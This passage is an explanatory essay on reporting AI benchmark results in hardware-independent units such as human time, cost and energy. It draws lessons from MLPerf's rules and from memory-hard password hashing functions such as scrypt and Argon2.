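Results can also be expressed in a unit that exists outside the test, as METR's time horizon does with human working time. A task that took a skilled programmer two hours in 2025 remains a two-hour task when chips improve or token prices fall. Ge and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the estimated difficulty of a task rose linearly with the logarithm of human time. If each doubling of the time adds 0.7 to the difficulty, a model that solves half of all one-hour tasks would solve 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. However, Fithian found that the relationship is not linear everywhere for METR's tasks.

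The time people need for a task also varies, depending on who does it, how well they know the code and which tools they have. A programmer with an AI assistant may need half as long as one without. Human time also describes only the task, and a model's success still depends on its configuration, as AISI's tests with larger token budgets showed.

Cost can be used to compare very different systems, including humans, because it measures what a buyer has to give up. ARC Prize reports the cost per task next to the score, so readers can see whether a high score came from a better system or from more spending. A cheaper run can also perform better, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3, so both cost and score depend on the configuration as well as the model.

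Prices also change for reasons unrelated to the technology. If OpenAI halved its token prices, repeating Astra's $26,000 run in the Standard scaffold would cost $13,000. A discount, a subsidy or a switch of provider would also change the cost. Testers should therefore publish the number of tokens of each type and the date of the price list. Anyone can then recalculate the cost of an old run at current prices, or compare two models using prices from the same day.

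Energy is a physical quantity, so no company can change it by editing a price list. von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry*, include energy efficiency and power draw among the metrics for AI benchmarks. But a new generation of chips may do the same calculation with half the energy, and the share that belongs to one request depends on how busy the server is. If a server draws 10 kilowatts, each request accounts for 200 watts when 50 share it and for 1,000 watts when 10 do. The tester also has to decide whether to count cooling. Someone who rents a model through an API usually can't measure any of this. (Cryptographers looked for a cost that varies as little as possible between kinds of hardware and settled on memory, for reasons that the next section explains.)

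### Rules from computer benchmarking

Engineers have long had to compare computers that do the same job in different ways. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast systems train and run machine-learning models. A system could gain speed by giving worse answers, so MLPerf also sets a quality target. The training tests measure how long a model takes to reach a fixed level of accuracy. In many of the tests for running a trained model, the system has to keep at least 99% of the reference version's accuracy.

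MLPerf also separates entries into two divisions. Entries in the closed division must use a model equivalent to the reference model, so differences in speed come from the hardware and the software that runs the model. The open division allows other models and methods for the same task, which leaves room for new ideas but means that its results don't isolate the effect of the hardware.

A quality target is an example of a known bound. MLPerf requires results to meet a quality standard set in advance, but lets the exact bits differ between chips. The same rule would suit companies that host open models. A provider could use any chip and number format, as long as its score stayed above 99% of the reference score. Checking this would take many runs. If the reference scores 80%, the provider may lose only 0.8 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, reliably detecting a loss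 of that size takes about 55 runs each for the provider and the reference.

Comparing models requires different rules, because the model is what varies. A closed division would accept any model but fix the scaffold, environment and limits. An open division would fix only the tasks and the scorer, and entrants would have to disclose everything else. ARC Prize's two results for Astra already come close to this arrangement.

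The quality target could carry over too. Instead of giving every model the same budget and comparing scores, a tester could set a pass rate and compare what each model needs to reach it. Consider again the three hypothetical models from the discussion of budgets, which score 50%, 44% and 42% with a million tokens and gain 5 points with each doubling. To reach 60%, they would need:

| | Tokens | Cost | Time |
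|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4.0 million** | $32 | 4.0 hours |
| Model B | 9.2 million | **$9** | 18.4 hours |
| Model C | 12.1 million | $49 | **3.0 hours** |

The budget needed to reach a target pass rate is often a more natural measure for a buyer, and it also suits a safety team that wants to know what a successful attack would cost. It doesn't produce a single ranking, since each model is best by one measure. The estimates are also less precise than they look. When each doubling of the budget adds only 5 points, an error of 2.2 points in the pass rate changes the required budget by about 36%. A model that levels off at 58% never reaches the target, so the table would have no entry for it, however cheap it was.

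Computer benchmarking also has long-documented problems. Von Laszewski and colleagues, writing for an MLCommons working group, warn that vendors may optimise hardware for the benchmark and neglect problems it doesn't cover. They add that supercomputer operators often run benchmarks with the whole machine to themselves, which shows the best achievable performance but not what users of a shared machine will get.

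An official closed division for agents would encourage the same behaviour. Developers would train their models to work well in the official scaffold, and the results would gradually become a poorer guide to how those models perform in other scaffolds. Von Laszewski and colleagues recommend a diverse set of benchmarks. For agents, this could mean running part of each test in a second scaffold that the organisers keep secret until the models are final. If a model's lead shrinks sharply in the second scaffold, much of that lead probably came from training for the official one.

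## What memory-hard functions show about hardware-independent cost

Cryptographers have worked for years on a narrower version of this problem. To protect passwords, they try to design computations that cost about as much to run on a custom chip as on an ordinary computer.

A well-run website stores a *hash* of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the server hashes the password she types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the database therefore has to guess, hashing likely passwords such as "123456" until a result matches. *Memory-Hard Functions* (Chen, 2019) explains that servers add a random string called a salt to each password before hashing it, so thieves can't prepare a table of hashes in advance. But the salt doesn't increase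 the computation needed for a single guess.

A chip designed for hashing can test password guesses very quickly. In *Stronger Key Derivation via Sequential Memory-Hard Functions*, Percival cites a study in which the average website password was about as hard to guess as a random choice from 2^42, or 4.4 trillion, possibilities. According to *Bandwidth-Hard Functions* (Blocki, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the Antminer S9, a Bitcoin-mining machine, computes 13.6 trillion hashes per second with the standard function SHA-256. A password cracker of the same speed would try all 4.4 trillion possibilities in a third of a second.

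### Why repeating the hash is not enough

The traditional remedy is to hash each password many times. Percival's laptop could repeat a function based on SHA-256 about 86,000 times in less than a tenth of a second, a delay that few users would notice. The cracker would then need almost eight hours instead of a third of a second.

This helps, but it multiplies the cost by 86,000 for both sides and so leaves the custom chip's advantage unchanged. Computing SHA-256 takes about 30 nanojoules of energy per byte on a laptop processor and 0.0012 on the Antminer S9, a ratio of 25,000. (Blocki and colleagues put the difference at about six orders of magnitude, but these figures imply slightly more than four.)

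Percival points out that cracking a password also gets cheaper every year, even if the server keeps adding repetitions so that a login always takes a tenth of a second. As circuits shrink, an attacker can fit more copies of the hashing circuit on a chip for the same money.

### Why cryptographers chose memory

A custom chip has such a large advantage because an attacker can leave out the many parts of an ordinary processor that hashing doesn't need and fill the chip with hashing circuits. Memory contains much less that he could leave out. Dryja, Liu and Park, in *Static-Memory-Hard Functions, and Modeling the Cost of Space vs. Time*, describe memory chips as an interchangeable commodity that manufacturers have already optimised, so the attacker and the honest user probably buy similar ones.

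Energy figures from 2017 show the contrast:

| Operation | Ordinary processor | Custom chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing SHA-256 | 30 nanojoules per byte | 0.0012 | 25,000 |
| Moving data to or from memory | 0.5 nanojoules per byte | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Memory also takes up space on a chip, which costs money. Percival estimated that, with technology from about 2002, a SHA-256 circuit covered 0.1 square millimetres and cost about one cent, and 16 mebibytes (MiB) of memory covered 13 square millimetres and cost about $1.30. If every guess needs that much memory, an attacker can buy less than a hundredth as many guessing circuits with the same budget, while the server uses memory it already has.

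Percival measures the cost of an attack as the price of the hardware multiplied by the time the attacker needs it. In an example from Blocki and colleagues, one guess occupies a gigabyte of memory for one second. A year has about 32 million seconds, so an attacker who wants to make a billion guesses a year has to buy about 32 gigabytes of memory, however fast the processors are.

A function can use a lot of memory and still be vulnerable to parallel attack. HEKS, a 1999 design, could fill as much memory as its user liked, but Percival found that many processors sharing that memory could finish the computation much sooner. An attacker would then need the memory only briefly for each guess. Percival therefore defined a stricter standard, the *sequential memory-hard function*. The ordinary method of computing such a function uses memory almost in proportion to its number of steps, and no parallel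 machine can make the product of memory and time grow substantially more slowly than it does with that method.

### How scrypt works

Percival's own design, scrypt, dates from 2009. At its centre is a short procedure with an adjustable number of blocks, N:

1. Turn the password and salt into a first block of data. Hash it to get the second block, hash that to get the third, and continue until there are N blocks in memory, numbered from 0 to N − 1.
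2. Hash the last block and call the result X.
3. Read X as a number, divide it by N and take the remainder. This gives the number of the block to read next. If X is 1,000,003 and N is 16,384, for example, the remainder is 579.
4. Combine X with that block and hash the result to get a new X.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the procedure has read N blocks. The last X is the output.

Nobody can tell which block comes next until the current step is complete. An attacker who knew the order in advance could delete blocks and recompute each one shortly before he needed it. With N blocks, his memory use, summed over time, would then grow in proportion to N^1.5 instead of N². For a million blocks, that is about a thousand times less, ignoring constant factors.

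An attacker can still save memory by keeping only some of the blocks. Suppose he keeps every tenth one. To read block 579, he starts from block 570 and hashes nine times. If he keeps every k-th block, he needs (k − 1)/2 extra hashes per read on average. Together with the N steps for filling the memory and the N steps for reading it, this comes to

N + N + N(k − 1)/2 = N(1.5 + k/2) steps.

| Blocks kept | Memory | Steps | Memory × steps |
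|---|---|---|---|
| All | N | 2N | 2N² |
| Every 2nd | N/2 | 2.5N | 1.25N² |
| Every 10th | N/10 | 6.5N | 0.65N² |
| Every 100th | N/100 | 51.5N | 0.515N² |

The product falls towards 0.5N² but never below it, so the attacker can use this method to reduce the product for each guess by up to a factor of four. He can't reduce it to the order of N, which for a million blocks would be a reduction by a factor of about a million.

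Besides N, scrypt has a setting r for the size of the blocks and a setting p for the number of independent copies of the procedure. One copy needs 128 × N × r bytes, which is 16 MiB when N is 16,384 and r is 8. Doubling N doubles both the memory and the time, so it makes an attack four times as expensive. Percival estimated what it would cost to build hardware that finds a random eight-character password in a year on average:

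| Function | Time per guess on a laptop | Cost of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| PBKDF2 (repeated hashing) | 0.1 seconds | $18,000 |
| bcrypt (repeated, with a little memory) | 0.095 seconds | $130,000 |
| scrypt, 16 MiB | 0.064 seconds | $4.8 million |
| PBKDF2 | 5.0 seconds | $920,000 |
| bcrypt | 3.0 seconds | $4.3 million |
| scrypt, 1,024 MiB | 3.8 seconds | $19 billion |

Between the two settings of scrypt, N increases by a factor of 64 and the cost of an attack by about 64², or 4,096. Bcrypt takes 32 times as long at its slower setting and costs only about 33 times as much to attack. Percival warns that the dollar amounts could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The comparison between functions is more reliable, because most of these errors would affect all of them.

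### Adding up the memory over time

Percival's measure multiplies a computation's running time by its peak memory use. Dryja and colleagues explain how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose a function runs for ten seconds but needs a gigabyte for only one of them. The measure gives 10 gigabyte-seconds. An attacker who starts a new guess every second can pass the same gigabyte from one guess to the next, so each guess uses only one gigabyte-second.

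*Cumulative memory complexity*, which Alwen and Serbinenko proposed in 2015, fixes this by adding up the memory in use at every step. In the example, it gives the correct value of one gigabyte-second. For scrypt, the ordinary method's memory use grows steadily from 0 to N blocks during the first N steps and stays at N for the next N, so the total is N²/2 + N² = 1.5N². No function that takes a number of steps proportional to N can have a total above the order of N², because it can fill at most one block per step.

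In 2017, Alwen, Chen and colleagues proved in *Scrypt is Maximally Memory-Hard* that scrypt reaches this order against every attacker, including one who stores combinations of blocks or deletes blocks between reads. They also reported that Percival's original analysis was incorrect, which meant people had relied on scrypt for eight years without a valid proof of its main property.

The proof starts from the cost of a single read. An attacker who has memory for m blocks needs at least about N/m steps to produce a randomly chosen block, so to do it in 10 steps he must have held about N/10 blocks just before he learned which one he needed. One step earlier, he was 11 steps away from the answer, so he must have held about N/11 blocks, and two steps earlier about N/12. If the previous read also took 10 steps, the total over those steps is at least

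N/10 + N/11 + … + N/19 ≈ 0.72N

An attacker who takes longer over each read can hold less memory but must hold it for more steps, so a faster or slower pace gives a similar total. For N reads, the total is therefore on the order of N².

The exact bound is looser than its order of growth suggests. For a million 256-bit blocks, it guarantees that any attack costs at least about 1/55 as much as the ordinary method. Keeping only every k-th block reduces the cost to a third, so the cost of the best possible attack lies between these two values. The proof also assumes an ideal hash function with completely random outputs, which no real hash function has.

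The best attack also depends on how heavily the cost measure weights memory and time. Dryja and colleagues show this for more complicated cases, but keeping only every k-th block illustrates it. If the cost is memory squared times time, which weights memory more heavily, keeping every hundredth block cuts the cost of a guess by a factor of almost 400. When time is weighted more heavily, as in memory times time squared, the attacker does best by keeping every third block, which cuts the cost by only 25%.

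### Counting energy as well

An attacker buys his chips once but pays for electricity as long as they run. Cumulative memory complexity predicts the electricity bill poorly, because some kinds of memory use very little energy to hold data. Moving data between the processor and main memory uses much more.

Blocki and colleagues credit Ren and Devadas with a second measure, *bandwidth hardness*, that counts this energy. A function is bandwidth-hard if an attacker has to either move a lot of data to and from main memory or do so much extra computing that he saves no energy.

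The energy figures above show how much such a function could achieve. In the best case, it moves one byte for every byte it hashes. With SHA-256, the ratio between the honest user's energy and the attacker's is then

(0.5 + 30) / (0.3 + 0.0012) ≈ 100

This ratio is far better than 25,000, but the custom chip still has a large advantage. Both sides use similar amounts of energy for memory, but hashing accounts for 98% of the honest user's energy. Many processors have special instructions for the AES cipher, which use only about 1.5 nanojoules per byte. If AES replaces SHA-256 and the attacker's energy use stays as low as before, the ratio falls to about 7. A resource that takes similar energy on all hardware therefore makes the whole computation fair only if it accounts for most of the energy used on both sides.

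The measure also depends on the attacker's *cache*, the small, fast memory next to the processor. If all of the function's data fits there, the attacker doesn't have to use main memory. In *Bandwidth-Hard Functions* (2018), Blocki, Ren and Zhou could prove bandwidth hardness for one widely used function, set to fill a gigabyte, only against caches of up to about 10 megabytes. The 2024 version of their work covers much larger caches and proves that scrypt has the best possible order of energy cost.

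### Argon2 and the choice of reading order

The unpredictable reading order that makes scrypt hard to attack can also reveal information about the password. Someone running another program on the same server can sometimes tell from small timing differences which parts of memory scrypt reads. If a thief learns which block scrypt read first, he can test a guess by running only the filling stage and checking whether it leads to the same block. He needs only the last value, so he can discard the others as he goes. The test eliminates nearly all wrong guesses and uses almost no memory.

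A *data-independent* function avoids the problem by reading its blocks in an order that doesn't depend on the password. *Memory-hard Functions* (Block, 2026) explains that such functions are provably less memory-hard than data-dependent ones like scrypt, which offer the best memory hardness but are vulnerable to this kind of spying.

Argon2d accesses memory in a data-dependent order, Argon2i uses a data-independent order, and Argon2id combines the two. Argon2 won the Password Hashing Competition, which ran from 2013 to 2015 and invited cryptographers to submit designs and look for weaknesses in each other's. According to Chen, the competition effectively required memory hardness, but most of the practical designs had no formal analysis, and researchers found attacks on many of them.

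Argon2i reads its memory blocks in a fixed order, and Alwen and Blocki showed that an attacker can exploit any such order. The attacker keeps a well-chosen set of blocks, deletes most of the rest, and uses many processors at once to recompute the deleted blocks shortly before they are needed. Blocki and Zhou later put the cumulative memory cost of the best attack on Argon2i between the orders of n^1.75 and n^1.767, where n is the number of blocks. With a million blocks, n² is about 25 times as large as n^1.767, but these formulas leave out constant factors, so the real saving could be quite different.

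Adding one random lower-case letter to a password would cancel an attacker's 25-fold gain, because it multiplies the number of guesses by 26.

Work on these functions continued after the competition. In *Memory-Hard Functions*, a talk at NIST, Blocki (2025) lists weaknesses in early definitions of memory hardness, better definitions, the attacks on Argon2i and improved designs. Because hardware and attacks keep changing, scrypt and Argon2 both let operators adjust how much memory and computation they require. In Argon2, which RFC 9106 describes, the operator chooses the amount of memory, the number of passes over it and the number of parallel lanes.

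### Custom chips for memory-hard currencies

Some digital currencies adopted memory-hard functions so that people with ordinary computers could compete with owners of custom chips. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to find a hash with certain properties, and the winner receives new coins. Owners of custom SHA-256 chips soon pushed out everyone else, so Litecoin used scrypt instead.

But Litecoin set N to 1,024 and r to 1, which requires only 128 × 1,024 × 1 bytes, or 128 KiB. By Percival's estimates, memory takes up about 99% of a scrypt chip's area at 16 MiB. At 128 KiB, it takes up 0.10 square millimetres, slightly less than the 0.12 that the hashing circuit needs. The data also fits easily into a cache, so the chip doesn't need main memory. Manufacturers went on to sell custom chips for Litecoin. Alwen and colleagues later proved that scrypt is memory-hard, but Litecoin's setting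 used too little memory for it to dominate the cost.

A small setting lets every computer in the network check the winning hash quickly. Ethereum's function Ethash and Zcash's function Equihash needed much more memory than Litecoin's, but custom machines for both appeared in 2018.

The functions may have had an effect even though these machines exist. Manufacturers build a chip when they expect to profit from it, and a mining chip that uses half as much electricity may be profitable enough. For a website, the same twofold advantage is a minor problem because it only halves the cost of cracking a password. Whether a function is good enough therefore depends on how much the attacker can gain as well as on the size of the cost advantage.

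### What AI testers can learn

The cryptographers' papers are about passwords and digital currencies, so applying their methods to AI tests is reasoning by analogy. The analogy is closest when a safety team wants to know how much an attacker would have to spend to carry out a cyberattack with a particular model.

The team has to say who the attacker is and what he pays for. "Hard to crack" became a precise claim only once cryptographers specified whether the attacker pays for chips or electricity and whether he makes one guess or a billion. AI tests need the same details. Suppose a criminal group spends $20,000 developing a good scaffold and then $10 per target running the model. Attacking one company costs $20,010, while attacking 10,000 companies costs $12 each. A test that reports only the $10 greatly understates the cost of attacking one company but is nearly right for 10,000.

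Testers should also base their measure on a resource whose use varies little between configurations. Tokens are a poor choice because Vats and Golev found that the number used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40 between scaffolds. To find a better resource, a tester could run the same model in several configurations and compare how much its use of tokens, money, energy and tool calls varies.

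The calculation with SHA-256 and AES also shows that this resource has to account for most of the cost. Suppose two companies charge the same for the virtual machine an agent works on, but one charges $10 for the tokens the agent uses and the other charges $1. If the machine costs $90, the totals are $100 and $91, so the choice of company hardly matters. But if the machine costs $1, the totals are $11 and $2, and the first company is more than five times as expensive.

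Cryptographers try to put an upper bound on the advantage that custom chips have over ordinary processors, such as the factor of 55 for scrypt, rather than claim that there is none. An AI tester could likewise report that a model solved between 52% and 57% of the tasks across three scaffolds and two inference stacks. That would be more informative than calling the benchmark independent of the architecture, but weaker than a proof, because a fourth scaffold could give a result outside the range.

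Inviting attacks may be the most useful practice for benchmark organisers to copy. Researchers found the weaknesses of Argon2i because its design was public and they had good reason to examine it. Organisers could offer a reward to anyone who gets a much higher score from the same model, or the same score for much less money. OpenAI made this kind of improvement without a reward when it tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. Unlike publishing a hash function, publishing a benchmark's tasks can weaken it, because developers may train their models on them. Organisers should therefore let outsiders work on a public sample and measure any improvement on private tasks.

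Finally, testers should expect to change their settings. A server typically stores the settings with each password hash, so it can use more demanding settings for new passwords and still check old ones. It can also upgrade an old hash when the user next logs in, because it briefly has the password again. Benchmark organisers can similarly publish the limits with every score and recalibrate them as models improve, as the Terminal-Bench team did for version 4.0. Old scores are harder to update because some of the models are no longer available.

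### Where the analogy fails

A hash function specifies every step of the computation. The honest user and the attacker must produce the same output, and for a function like scrypt, they have no known way around the long chain of hashes. Their costs differ mainly because of their hardware and how they trade memory against time. With a bug report, only the required result is specified, so agents can do very different amounts of work to reach it. One agent may read a whole code repository before it finds the faulty line, while another looks in the right file immediately and may be much cheaper to run, even on worse hardware.

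This also rules out the kind of proof that cryptographers rely on. Percival remarks in *scrypt*, the slides for a talk about the function, that it is much easier to prove how much time and space an algorithm takes than to prove the minimum any algorithm would need. Even for a procedure as short as scrypt's, the original proof was wrong and a correct one took eight years. Repairing software has no comparably simple structure to analyse. A test can show that an agent fixed a bug for $5, but not that $5 is the minimum, because a better model or scaffold might fix it for 50 cents.

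AI agents often fail, so tests of them have to measure success rate as well as cost. Cryptographers can compare implementations of scrypt by cost alone because every correct implementation always gives the right output. Suppose an agent's task costs $4 per attempt in one scaffold, with a 50% chance of success, and $9 in another, with a 90% chance. An attacker who can recognise a success and keep trying should choose the first scaffold, where he pays $8 per success on average instead of $10. A bank that gets only one attempt at a customer's request may well prefer the second because it is more likely to succeed.

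Cryptographers were also free to invent the task. Nobody needs scrypt's output for its own sake, so Percival could make it use as much memory as an ordinary computer can handle. An AI tester could make costs more similar across hardware by requiring every coding task to fill a gigabyte of memory, but the test would then be a worse measure of how well agents write software.
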